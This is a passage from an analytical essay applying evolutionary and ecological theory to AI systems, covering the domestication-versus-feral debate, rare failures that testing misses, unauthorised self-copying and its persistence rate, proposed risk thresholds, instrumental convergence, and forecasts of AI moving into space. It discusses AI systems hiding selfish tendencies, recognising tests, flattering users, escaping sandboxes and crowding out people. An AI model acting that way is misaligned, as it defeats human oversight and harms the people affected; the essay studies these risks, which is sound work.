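Human breeders can also select for harmful traits. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". They claim only that the outcome depends on what breeders want, so selfishness is not the default.

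Hendrycks would say that market competition keeps breeders from prioritizing safety. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely. Carelessness put airlines at a competitive disadvantage because passengers, regulators and courts punished it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

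However, airline passengers bear the risk themselves, and crashes make the news. A company whose AI system deceives other people bears little of the harm, and its customers may never hear about it. In such cases, regulation and liability law would have to provide most of the pressure for safety that customer demand provides in aviation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that this may be harder for AI, because it has so many uses and its inner workings are opaque.

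An AI system that understood how people select might also hide its selfish tendencies. Boudry and Friederich object that this reasoning is circular, because a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had some. But natural selection can spread a trait regardless of how it first arose. If training occasionally produced a slightly selfish system that hid its selfishness well, selection could favor that system. Their stronger objection is that for selfishness to build up by selection, it would have to increase a little over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it at any stage.

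Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They call this going feral, after domestic animals that return to the wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that many domesticated organisms have gone feral even though domestication often leaves them less able to thrive in nature. So it would be unwise to assume that today's AI systems couldn't go feral just because they never had to survive without people.

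Even a feral AI system might not evolve blindly. If it had foresight, it could act as the breeder and design its successors according to its own criteria. But if several such systems competed for the same hardware, each would be under pressure to build competitive successors, much as companies are now.

### Breeder and ecosystem settings

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues drew nearly the same distinction, between breeder settings under human control and ecosystem settings under open competition. They expect ecosystem settings to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, because these have evolved even in very simple digital systems. They think AI could become dangerous in this way long before it matches human intelligence.

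In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry welcomed the distinction but disputed how close the ecosystem setting is. Boudry repeated the objection in a commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026, and Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answered the reply.

### What testing can miss

Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even while humans control it. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour alone, and behavioural tests are bad at finding rare failures.

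Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one task in a million. A developer who runs 10,000 independent tests has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. If a million copies then perform 100 tasks a day each, there will be about 100 failures a day. The developer is even less likely to see a failure if the system can recognise a test. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which sold cars whose software reduced emissions only during emissions tests.

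Boudry grants that judging by behaviour carries risks but points out that breeders have always done it. They bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. This shows that people can domesticate something they do not understand, but a rare defect in one dog doesn't affect the others. A defect in a popular model is present in all of its copies at once, so the example of dogs doesn't show that selecting AI systems by behaviour is safe enough.

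Still, selection does not necessarily favour an undetected flaw. Breeders cannot breed for a trait they cannot see, so it will spread only by chance or because it helps systems multiply in some other way. Most rare failures would therefore be accidents, possibly serious, with no tendency to become more common. Unauthorised copying is the important exception, because a system that copied itself only once in a billion tasks could still found a lineage outside human control. From then on, its ability to copy itself would affect how many descendants it left.

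### Whose interest deception serves

Müller and colleagues add that deception would give AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. The argument is the same whether the deception evolved or emerged from training.

Boudry replies that language models do not really deceive anyone. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with false eyes on its wings knows nothing about them, but genes for false eyes become more common because the false eyes fool birds. But fooling a user does not affect how many copies of a deployed language model there will be. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems trying to survive. Many AI products also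 consist of dozens of models that start up for one task and then shut down, so there may be no lasting individual that could benefit from deception.

Drexler's point is a useful correction, but the feedback loop largely remains, operating through users and developers. Suppose one training procedure produces models that flatter users and another produces models that correct them. If users prefer flattery, the company will use the flattering procedure again and its rivals may imitate it. Flattery then becomes more common among AI systems because it works on people, even though no flattering model gains anything. Hendrycks similarly notes that a product can be adopted merely because it appears useful. In such cases, the lineage consists of training procedures, which developers reproduce by reusing and copying them.

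Boudry is right that this does not give a model a drive to survive. But a model can do harm without one, for example by imitating a blackmailer well enough to obtain a password. Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

### How close an ecosystem setting is

Müller and colleagues rely mainly on the self-copying experiments described earlier. These show that an AI system can make an unauthorised copy, but an ecosystem setting also requires a population of such copies to persist.

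Whether it lasts depends on how fast the copies multiply and how fast people remove them. If each unauthorised system makes copies at a rate $b$ and people shut it down at a rate $\delta$, it makes on average

$$R = \frac{b}{\delta}$$

copies before it disappears. Epidemiologists use the same number to predict whether an infection will spread. If $R$ is below 1, every such lineage eventually dies out. With $R = 0.9$, for example, one escaped system leads to an average of ten systems in all, including itself. If $R$ is above 1, the lineage may still die out early through bad luck, but it has a chance of $1 - 1/R$ of surviving. That is 17% for $R = 1.2$, and ten separate escapes would have an 84% chance of establishing at least one lasting lineage.

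The copying experiments provide some evidence about $b$, though only in test conditions, and hardly any about $\delta$, which depends on how quickly companies notice stolen computing time, how hard copies are to find, and whether defenders use AI systems of their own. Commenters on Boudry's essay mention an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This is evidence that AI systems can reach hardware they have no permission to use, but not that they could keep it.

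Evolution could change $R$. Boudry writes in Quillette that the replicators best at evading destruction are the ones that reproduce, which helps explain why humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But such evolution requires heritable variation. If a lineage copied itself exactly, every copy would have the same weaknesses, so a method that detected one copy could detect them all.

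Müller and colleagues also asked whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI systems have no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans were known before 2020, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, or that anyone could foresee every way in which AI might go feral. If Boudry is right, regulators would do better to limit unsupervised copying in general than to block particular routes.

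### Precaution and thresholds

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They conclude that, because some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable response is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

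Boudry objects that this rule accounts for the risks of a technology but not the harm of doing without it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But Boudry is open to a narrower principle for risks that are catastrophic and irreversible.

Müller and colleagues infer more than the principle they cite supports. The Rio principle calls for cost-effective measures, and judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires considering its costs. This part of the disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds, because Müller and colleagues want controls on replication and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would have few drawbacks as long as few people have a legitimate use for these agents.

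A ban needs a definition of what it forbids. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to enforce until regulators can test for it. They propose checking each AI system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or weights persist from one version to the next.
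- Something varies them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, market success or evasion of controls.
- It has access to the outside world through web browsers, cloud computing, robots or other tools.

Developers of high-impact systems would keep records of descent, much as pedigree breeders do. They would also have to follow fixed limits, including no unsupervised deployment of new copies and "no autonomous cloud acquisition", meaning an AI system could not obtain cloud computing by itself.

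The list improves on testing models one at a time, because a harmless model can be part of a system that evolves. But despite the title, Rana and Singh give no numerical thresholds. Many ordinary products have some of the five properties, and it isn't clear how much of each would be too much. An estimate of $R$ for unauthorised copies would be closer to a true threshold, but it would be much harder to obtain.

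### Mixed cases

Controlling reproduction can mean making the copies or setting the criterion for which systems get copied. The breeder does both in a kennel, but in AI development one party may make the copies while another sets the criterion.

If a firm must deploy whichever model earns the most or go out of business, its managers still make every copy, so by the biologists' standard its models are domesticated. But customers set the criterion for choosing models by what they pay for, and rivals and the law limit how far the firm can depart from it. A manager who prefers a safer, less profitable model can deploy it, but the firm will shrink and its preference will count for less in the industry. Hendrycks calls this natural selection, and Boudry and Friederich call it domestication. Both descriptions are accurate, but we can't tell from either which traits will spread, because that depends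 on what is profitable. In the simulated market described earlier, for example, a charge for each token was enough to shorten the agents' answers.

If the firm spends its profits on chips to run its best-earning model, a model that earns more will get more hardware, even if it has no access to money and no tendency to seek any. Governments can change which models get more hardware without approving each copy. For instance, making firms liable for harm changes which models earn the most.

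Thousands of users, rather than a single breeder, decide which versions of an open-weight model are copied. Each user who downloads, modifies and republishes the model chooses a version by their own criterion, such as good answers in English or a licence that allows commercial use. No one sets a criterion for the whole population, and the combined choices can change it in ways that no user intended. For example, the descendants that Laufer and colleagues traced tended to lose languages other than English. Cowen's expectation that people will copy what pleases them fits this case best. Many users also have only one graphics card, so their choices probably favour models that need less hardware, which is the opposite of selection for acquiring hardware.

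Control is also harder to restore here than in the firm, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers. If one user out of thousands wants an agent that copies itself without supervision, the other users' preferences will not prevent it.

Finally, an agent could sell its services online, rent its own servers and start a copy whenever it can afford one. Customers pay it and a hosting company accepts its money, but nobody decides whether it should reproduce. That depends on whether it is solvent. This is an ecosystem setting even though the agent never breaks into anything. The ban on autonomous cloud acquisition that Rana and Singh propose would rule it out.

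In this case, selection would directly favor agents that acquire more resources. Suppose an agent pays $20 a day for its server and needs $300 to set up a copy. If it earns $30 a day, it can make a copy every 30 days. If it earns $40 a day, it can make one every 15 days, so earning a third more doubles its rate of reproduction. The contracts Cowen has in mind would be of little use, because they rely on an employer to reward the agent, and this agent keeps its own profits.

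The hosting company or a bank could still stop the agent by closing its account. But if they did so only when they recognised an AI customer, agents that passed for human would leave more copies. If the agents multiplied unchecked, they would compete for the same customers and drive down each other's income. Once income fell to $20 a day, an average agent could pay for its server but not for a copy, and only agents with higher earnings or lower costs could still reproduce.

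## Whether AI systems would move to where resources are

An agent that sells its services online and rents its own server could cut its costs by moving to a place where electricity is cheaper. It might compare prices and decide to move, but a population of agents can also shift toward cheap electricity without any of them comparing prices. If agents start copies wherever they happen to find a server, only the copies in cheap places will have money left over to reproduce, so after a while most agents will be running on cheap electricity. Planning and selection can both bring AI systems to where the resources are, and forecasts that AI will spread into space often rely on both without separating them.

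### Planning and selection

Philosophers call the planner's reason instrumental convergence. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would help it choose moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has a reason to get both, even by breaking into computers and robbing banks, and to get them early so that it can use them for longer and keep others from using them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue resources and a few other things, because these would improve the odds of achieving a wide range of goals.

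Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents usually have several goals. Even if resources would help with one goal, that does not show how much of the others an agent would give up to get them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law.

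Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney represents an agent's choices as a decision tree, draws its goals at random, and finds that power helps with most goals. But for many pairs of options, which one gives more power depends on the goal. Moving to the asteroid belt might be such a case, because it would give a system more raw material but take it far from Earth's chip factories. Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

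Lineages of AI systems that reach sites rich in resources can become more numerous whatever their goals, because selection does not require goals. *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes optimisation inside a system, which works through the system's goals, from selection from outside, which favours any components whose effects help to maintain and replicate them.

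Selection can also favor moving when a system that plans ahead would choose to stay. Suppose hardware, and with it the number of systems, doubles every two years on Earth and every year in some richer place, but the journey takes ten years, during which a system builds nothing. After 12 years, a system that stayed has become 64 systems and one that left has become 4. A system that needs results within 20 years should therefore stay, however useful resources are to it. The two groups are equal in size at 20 years, and by 40 years the descendants of the system that left outnumber the others by 1,024 to 1. If one system in a hundred leaves at the start, perhaps by mistake, the leavers' descendants will make up 91% of all systems after 40 years, provided neither place fills up. This happens even if the descendants don't inherit a tendency to move, because they start out in the richer place, but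 any such tendency they do inherit spreads with them.

Conversely, a system might travel to the richest site in the solar system but leave no descendants because it uses all the energy there to search for prime numbers. Its move would still be a textbook case of instrumental convergence.

### Three forecasts

In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Moravec (1993) predicted that fully automated companies would move into space, mainly because of taxes. He expected such companies by the middle of this century, with humans still taxing them and buying their products. The companies would first look for cheap sites on Earth, including places that people find too hot, too dry or too poisonous. High taxes on large and dangerous facilities would then drive them off the planet, as would the need for huge research projects to keep up with competitors. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could use local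 material and energy to grow to almost any size.

Selection enters Moravec's forecast later, when some colonies have outlived their parent companies and redesign themselves as they please. They plan ahead, but no planner can foresee much about rivals more complex than itself, so "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter". Moravec expects some colonies to settle close to the Sun, others to settle among the comets, and others to leave for nearby stars.

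In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), Schmidhuber notes that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and that space is hostile to people but friendly to suitable robots. He therefore expects "innumerable self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt and beyond", and eventually throughout the galaxy. In a talk reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said that AIs "are going to realize" that most resources are in space, which would give them a reason to plan a move there. But *Falling Walls* also describes many kinds of AI competing intensely in changing niches. In such a world, the systems that left could come to outnumber the rest even if most saw no reason to go.

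In *We Colonize The Sun First*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) argues that Earth would first run out of energy and the capacity to get rid of heat, because it contains an enormous amount of raw material and robots can recycle material but not energy. He expects robots that leave for lack of energy to go where most of it is, crowding in near the Sun, just far enough out that their materials stay solid without refrigeration. For a long time, elements other than hydrogen and helium would come mostly from Mercury. According to the online essay *On eating the sun*, the Sun also contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth.

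Hanson expects activity to stay clumped around Earth until energy runs short. People have spent only a few percent of their income on energy and raw materials, and being near other people has been worth much more to them. He thinks Earth can support recent rates of economic growth for at least several more centuries.

The asteroid belt is a poor place to collect sunlight. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so a solar panel at Mercury's distance from the Sun collects nearly fifty times as much power as the same panel in the middle of the belt. Asteroids do offer material that machines can lift with little energy, because their gravity is so weak. Schmidhuber's version would make more sense if material ran short before energy, or if the factories brought another source of power. Hanson similarly concedes that his own forecast would be wrong if fusion fuel from the gas giant planets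 were the cheapest source of energy for a long period and the economy moved there to save on transport. He thinks this less likely because people are now getting more practice with solar technology than with fusion.

### What holds hardware in place

Clumping is the advantage of being near others. A data center needs spare parts, repairs, new chips and customers, so a site with twice the energy may be worth less than one near Earth if a broken part takes a year to replace. This advantage keeps hardware near Earth as long as most of the economy is there. If enough of the economy moved, the same advantage would draw the rest after it and speed up the move.

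Transport costs depend on what has to travel. Hanson thinks it would be cheaper to carry matter to the Sun than energy away from it. AI has an advantage over most industries because it produces information, which a data center can send by radio or laser. An aluminium smelter that moves to cheap power still has to ship the metal.

Signals take time, however. The table gives the strength of sunlight in four places and how long a signal takes to reach Earth.

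| Place | Sunlight, compared with Earth's distance | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit 1,000 km up | The same | 0.003 seconds |
| The Moon | The same | 1.3 seconds |
| Mercury's distance from the Sun | 6.7 times as strong | 5 to 12 minutes |
| Middle of the asteroid belt | One seventh as strong | 14 to 31 minutes |

If a task in the asteroid belt required a thousand exchanges with someone on Earth, each starting only after the last had finished, signal travel alone would take about 20 days, even with the belt at its closest. A calculation that ran for a month and reported once would lose almost no time. Systems that get their resources by talking to people would therefore have to stay near them, while systems that do long calculations, or trade mostly with other machines nearby, could move away from Earth.

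Cooling is harder in space than the cold suggests. There is no air or water to carry heat away, so a radiator has to give it off as infrared light. A perfect radiator sheds

$$P = \sigma T^4$$

watts per square metre, where $T$ is its temperature above absolute zero and $\sigma$ is a constant of nature, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$. At 27°C that is about 460 watts, so a one-gigawatt data center would need a little over two square kilometres of radiating surface. At 127°C it would need less than a third of that. Chips that tolerate heat would thus be a great help near the Sun, where the radiators would also need shade. Hanson expects crowded robot cities on Earth to have developed such chips already.

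Some people expect computers to move outwards instead, to where it is colder. The minimum energy to erase one bit is proportional to temperature, so a cold computer could in principle do more with each joule. Hanson doubts that this matters, and the radiator formula is one reason to agree. Halving the temperature halves the minimum energy, but each watt then needs sixteen times the radiating area, so the same work would need eight times as much radiator.

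### How a population would divide between sites

Ecologists have a simple model of how animals spread over feeding grounds of different quality, the ideal free distribution. "Ideal" means that every animal knows where it would get the most food, and "free" means that it can go there at no cost. Animals then keep moving until nobody can do better elsewhere, at which point intake per head is equal everywhere:

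$$\frac{S_1}{N_1} = \frac{S_2}{N_2}$$

Here $S$ is the usable supply at a site and $N$ the number of consumers there.

Suppose one site supplies 100 units of energy and another 300, but half of the second site's supply is lost in transport. The usable supplies are then 100 and 150 units, so a population of 250 AI systems would split into 100 at the first site and 150 at the second, with one unit for each system. Without the loss, three quarters of the systems would be at the second site. If two thirds of the second site's energy were lost, the systems would split evenly between the sites.

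The same split can arise without any system moving to a better site. If each system needs one unit of energy to keep running and copies itself whenever there is energy to spare, a few systems at each site will multiply until there are 100 at the first and 150 at the second. Someone who saw only the final distribution could not tell whether the systems had moved to those sites or multiplied there.

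Real AI systems would probably depart from the model, partly because systems that cluster together can benefit from newcomers. A system that moved alone to an empty site would have 150 units to itself but no other systems to make its spare parts. Moving might therefore benefit a hundred systems if they went together, but not any one of them if it went alone. The richer site could then stay empty for a long time.

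Occupants may also keep others out. If the first 50 systems at the second site excluded the rest, they would have three units each, while the remaining 200 would share 100 units at the first site, or half a unit each. Arriving early would then matter more than using energy well, which is the reason Omohundro gives for systems to want resources soon.

### How soon Earth would run short

The International Energy Agency put data centers' electricity use in 2025 at about 485 terawatt-hours. Spread over a year, that is an average of 55 gigawatts. The number of doublings needed to reach some larger amount of power $P$ is

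$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{P}{55\ \text{GW}}\right)$$

| Target | Power | Doublings | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 terawatts | 22 | 22 | 110 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion terawatts | 53 | 53 | 265 |

Once AI systems used all the sunlight that reaches Earth, their energy use would have to double only 31 more times to match the Sun's total output, which is about 2.2 billion times larger. Conflict with people would start well before the systems used all of Earth's sunlight. Using one percent of it is 15 doublings away, and people, farms and forests already occupy much of the land where the panels would have to go.

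Fusion or nuclear power would not extend Earth's limit by much, because all the energy ends up as heat. In the simplest physical model, without climate feedbacks, 15 doublings powered by fusion would warm the surface by about 1°C, and 21 doublings by about 50°C. This is why Hanson counts cooling together with energy.

Growth may not continue at either rate. Shortages of chips, money or customers could stop it long before sunlight did, and better chips would allow more computing from the same power. The timing also depends strongly on the growth rate. Hanson's estimate of several centuries assumes that the economy grows about as fast as it has recently, while data centers that doubled their power every five years would reach the limit set by sunlight in roughly one century.

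### Where AI hardware is going now

For now, people decide where AI hardware goes, and some want to put it in space. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio in the United States, conditionally approved part of SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to a million data-center satellites. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) gives the schedule: one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040.

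SpaceX told the FCC that computing in orbit could get around shortages of power, land and cooling on the ground. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, points out that it would also avoid regulatory limits on ground-based data centers. The FCC has its own rules, though, and its order records objections from two satellite companies and the American Astronomical Society about debris, collisions and harm to astronomy. The approval is not evidence that the plan will work, and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists technical feasibility among the open questions.

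Even if the plan works, this is a very short move. The approved orbits are 500 to 1,002 km up, which is closer to many customers than a data center across the country. If each satellite had 100 kilowatts for its computers, a million of them would use 100 gigawatts, less than twice what data centers used in 2025. Adding that to the 2025 level would be about one and a half of the 22 doublings, and SpaceX has until 2040 to do it. Elon Musk, who runs the company, has said that it could also add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on the ground in 2027, according to EconoTimes. This fits Hanson's expectation that activity will stay near Earth for a long time.

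SpaceX chooses sites for its own commercial reasons, and the models run wherever their owners put them, so a move to orbit would not be evidence that AI systems seek out energy. If power in orbit turned out to be cheap, owners who used it could run more copies, and whichever models they owned would become more common. This would select for owners with good sites, but it would select for a trait of the models only if some were better suited to orbit, for example because they worked better despite errors caused by radiation.

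Competition for hardware on Earth is easier to document. Hintze writes that the competition for "chips and energy" has arguably begun, and cites Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* (2026), by Jeroen Kusters and colleagues. The price of the main memory chips used in AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and Kusters and colleagues expected it to quadruple over the year. Chipmakers were switching production from ordinary memory to the kinds that AI data centers buy, so phone and personal computer buyers face higher prices too. A new memory factory takes three to five years to build and bring up to full production, so the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030. Three companies control 95% of the world's supply, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

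This supports half of Hintze's phrase, because Kusters and colleagues discuss competition for chips but not for energy. They describe companies outbidding other customers rather than AI lineages competing with one another. Hintze considers lineages of language models that compete for computing power and energy "still far off". The shortage does matter for location, because a data center in orbit may avoid the wait for grid power but needs the same memory chips as one in Texas.

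### Machines that build machines

Moravec's seed colonies and Schmidhuber's robot factories would have to build most of their own equipment from local material. Ellery's *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* (2017) describes how far engineers had got with this. Ellery argues that the Moon has almost all the materials a self-replicating machine would need, if designers accept some substitutes, such as electromagnets in place of magnets made from rare metals.

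Making the parts is harder. The RepRap 3D printer can print its own plastic parts, but not its metal parts, motors, electronics or power supply. Ellery's team had printed motor cores from plastic filled with iron particles, and had made the coils with a light-based printing process. The team had not yet combined these into a fully printed motor, and assembly still took manual work. It had not printed any electronics either. For those, Ellery proposed vacuum tubes, which need only metals and glass that the Moon can supply. The most advanced robot controller described was a circuit of two artificial neurons that kept a desktop rover from hitting obstacles.

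Ellery expected a working prototype within six years, and calculated that one complete machine on the Moon could become about a million in another six. The calculation assumes that each machine builds two more every six months. Twelve rounds of tripling give 531,441 machines, so the arithmetic is about right, but the estimate does not account for breakdowns or shortages of power or ore.

Electronics are the biggest obstacle for AI. Vacuum tubes may be good enough to steer a rover, but a modern AI chip has billions of transistors, and nobody could run a large language model at a useful speed on tubes. A colony built with Ellery's methods could make its own frames, motors and perhaps solar power, but it would still have to import every advanced chip. Chips are light, so shipping them would be a minor problem, but the colony's computing power could grow only as fast as factories on Earth supplied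 them, and whoever controlled those factories could stop that growth by refusing to sell.

### Whether Earth would be spared

AI systems might leave Earth alone if nearly all the energy is elsewhere. Schmidhuber expects most of them to be more interested in space, while some remain fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that the size of the solar system does not protect Earth. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose 0.000000045% of its energy by leaving a hole for sunlight to reach Earth. That is the same proportion as $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault would not give someone $77 just because it is a tiny share of his wealth. The superintelligence would need some reason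 to want people to live. If it had one, it would not need a large solar system to spare them, since about 800 gigawatts would be enough to power every human body.

Trade might not help either. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent allocates resources among separate regions of the universe. The agent trades only while trading gains it more than taking things by force, and it leaves inhabited regions alone only if it places some value on what is there.

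This follows from the model's assumptions, which Tarsney considers too specific to support a general claim about agents. Thorstad would add that the agents in such arguments have to be almost completely indifferent to people, and that nobody has shown that real systems will be. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more powerful system would do. These objections don't affect Yudkowsky's narrower point, which concerns only systems that don't care about people.

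*Substrate Needs Convergence* argues, more pessimistically, that selection would lead any self-sufficient ecosystem of machines to expand until Earth was uninhabitable, whatever its designers intended. *The convergent dynamic we missed* cites an estimate that this would take less than 500 years. The reasoning is that hardware and human bodies need different conditions, and that no safeguard could catch all the small changes that favour hardware. Neither text derives this from a model, and it is a very strong claim to make about any such ecosystem. Schmidhuber also points to physical differences, but he thinks machines would leave Earth because hardware tolerates heat, cold and vacuum. Machines' physical needs alone therefore don't settle whether they would remake Earth or go elsewhere.

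AI systems shaped by selection may be more likely to leave Earth its sunlight than Yudkowsky's planner, which cares only about its income and so takes every gain, however small. A growth difference of 0.000000045% produces very weak selection. If two lineages shared the Sun's output, and one grew more slowly by that fraction because it left Earth its sunlight, the population would have to double more than two billion times before the restrained lineage's size relative to the other fell by half. Restraint could easily persist that long for other reasons.

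That holds only once AI systems are using most of the Sun's output. Data centers use 55 gigawatts, and the sunlight reaching Earth is about three million times that. A lineage that refused to use more of this sunlight would give up nearly all the growth available near Earth, and lineages that used it would quickly outgrow the others. Clumping and the location of chip factories would also keep hardware on or near Earth during this early period. In Hanson's forecast, robots leave because Earth has already run out of energy. So if selection threatens Earth's resources, the danger is greatest early on, when Earth is still the easiest place to expand.

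Later restraint would not be safe by default either, because a single lineage with different habits could block the light, so somebody would have to enforce the exception. Moravec expects people to do this from the start, through taxes that push heavy industry off the planet and through laws, built into the companies' software, that make the companies act together against outlaws. He suggests extending those laws to cover defence of the whole planet, since the colonies that leave will eventually stop obeying the laws.

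## What ecological theory predicts about the traits that win

In ecological models, competition favours the systems that take the most energy and hardware only under some conditions. Under others, a lineage that needs very little can drive out one that takes a great deal.

### Growth and thrift

An AI system that used twice the electricity to copy itself slightly sooner would do well while there was spare electricity, when only speed matters, but badly once all the electricity was in use, because the extra electricity it used could have kept another copy running.

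The ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson called selection in these two situations r-selection and K-selection, after the growth rate (r) and carrying capacity (K) in the logistic equation. As *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology* recounts, Eric Pianka then linked small bodies, early maturity and many offspring to r-selection, and the opposite traits to K-selection. Biologists now treat these links with caution. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* points out that the supposed r-traits can also evolve in stable, crowded populations if enough individuals die early. By the same reasoning, a population of short-lived, quickly copied AI agents would not show that resources were plentiful, because people might just be shutting many agents down.

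The scheme also assumes that a lineage must trade one quality for the other. *Relationships between intrinsic population growth rate, carrying capacity and metabolism* (Marshall, Cameron and Loreau, 2023) uses the older form of the logistic equation that Mallet prefers, in which the carrying capacity is $r/\alpha$. If the growth rate $r$ rises and the crowding effect $\alpha$ stays the same, the carrying capacity rises too, so an AI system that crashed less often could increase both. When $r$ rises, the carrying capacity falls only if $\alpha$ rises by a larger proportion.

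That does seem to happen often. When Marshall and colleagues compared strains of the same microbe in 36 environments, faster growth went with a lower carrying capacity in 29 of them, a higher one in 4, and neither in 3. They explain that an organism whose metabolism runs twice as fast removes food twice as quickly and also needs twice as much, so $\alpha$ quadruples while $r$ doubles, and the carrying capacity halves. Similarly, running a computer chip faster usually raises its power use more than proportionally.

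### The lowest requirement wins

The ecologist David Tilman worked out which lineage wins when several depend on one scarce resource. Suppose a lineage's growth per head is

$$g = \frac{uR}{K + R} - m$$

Here $R$ is the amount of the resource that nobody is using, $u$ is the fastest possible rate of reproduction, and $m$ is the rate at which members are lost. $K$ no longer means carrying capacity. It is now the amount of free resource at which reproduction runs at half its maximum speed, so a thrifty lineage has a low $K$. The lineage neither grows nor shrinks when $uR = m(K + R)$, which gives

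$$R^* = \frac{mK}{u - m}$$

The lineage grows as long as there is more free resource than $R^*$, and its growth uses up more of the resource. Growth stops when only $R^*$ is left. Any rival that needs more than that is shrinking by then, so the lineage with the lowest $R^*$ excludes the rest.

Take two lineages that both lose members at a rate of 0.2:

| | Lineage A | Lineage B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reproduction, $u$ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
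| Half-speed amount, $K$ | 10 | 1 |
| Growth when $R = 100$ | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Requirement, $R^*$ | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Growth when $R = 0.67$ | −0.14 | 0 |

At first, A grows more than twice as fast as B. B grows faster once the free resource falls below 8 units. When B has drawn the resource down to 0.67 units, A's population halves about every five units of time until it is gone. Ecologists call a lineage like A an opportunist and one like B a gleaner.

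Tests have mostly supported the rule. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75% of tests supported the theory's predictions. But most tests used grasslands or phytoplankton, according to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*.

Requirements can also evolve. Bernhardt, Kratina and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*, kept single-celled algae short of one resource at a time for about 285 generations. In all five populations short of phosphorus, the phosphorus requirement fell, by 43% to 85%. Of the five populations short of nitrogen, two evolved a lower nitrogen requirement, two did not change and one evolved a higher requirement. None of the five populations kept in dim light came to need less light. So scarcity creates selection for lower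 requirements, but a population may lack the variation to respond, or may already be close to its limit. Across the populations, faster maximum growth tended to go with higher requirements, as in the example of A and B.

### Tilman's rule for AI systems

Each symbol has a rough counterpart for AI lineages.

| Symbol | Meaning for an AI lineage | Where the translation strains |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | Copies per system per month when hardware is unlimited | A redesign can change it overnight |
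| $K$ | Free computing capacity at which copying runs at half speed | High prices, more than difficulty in finding hardware, slow copying down |
| $m$ | Share of systems lost per month to shutdowns, breakdowns and unpaid bills | The hardware often survives, and its owner can restart the system |
| $R$ | Powered hardware that nobody is using and anyone may take | Most hardware has an owner |

In a market for computing, scarcity raises the price. The winner would be the lineage that could still replace its losses at a price no rival could afford. It could do this by using less hardware for each task or by earning more from the same hardware, so selection for a low $R^*$ is partly selection for skill at getting resources. *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution* (Ofria, Adami and Collier) reports both effects in self-replicating programs. The programs shrank when all received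 equal processor time, but gained abilities when they could earn more of it.

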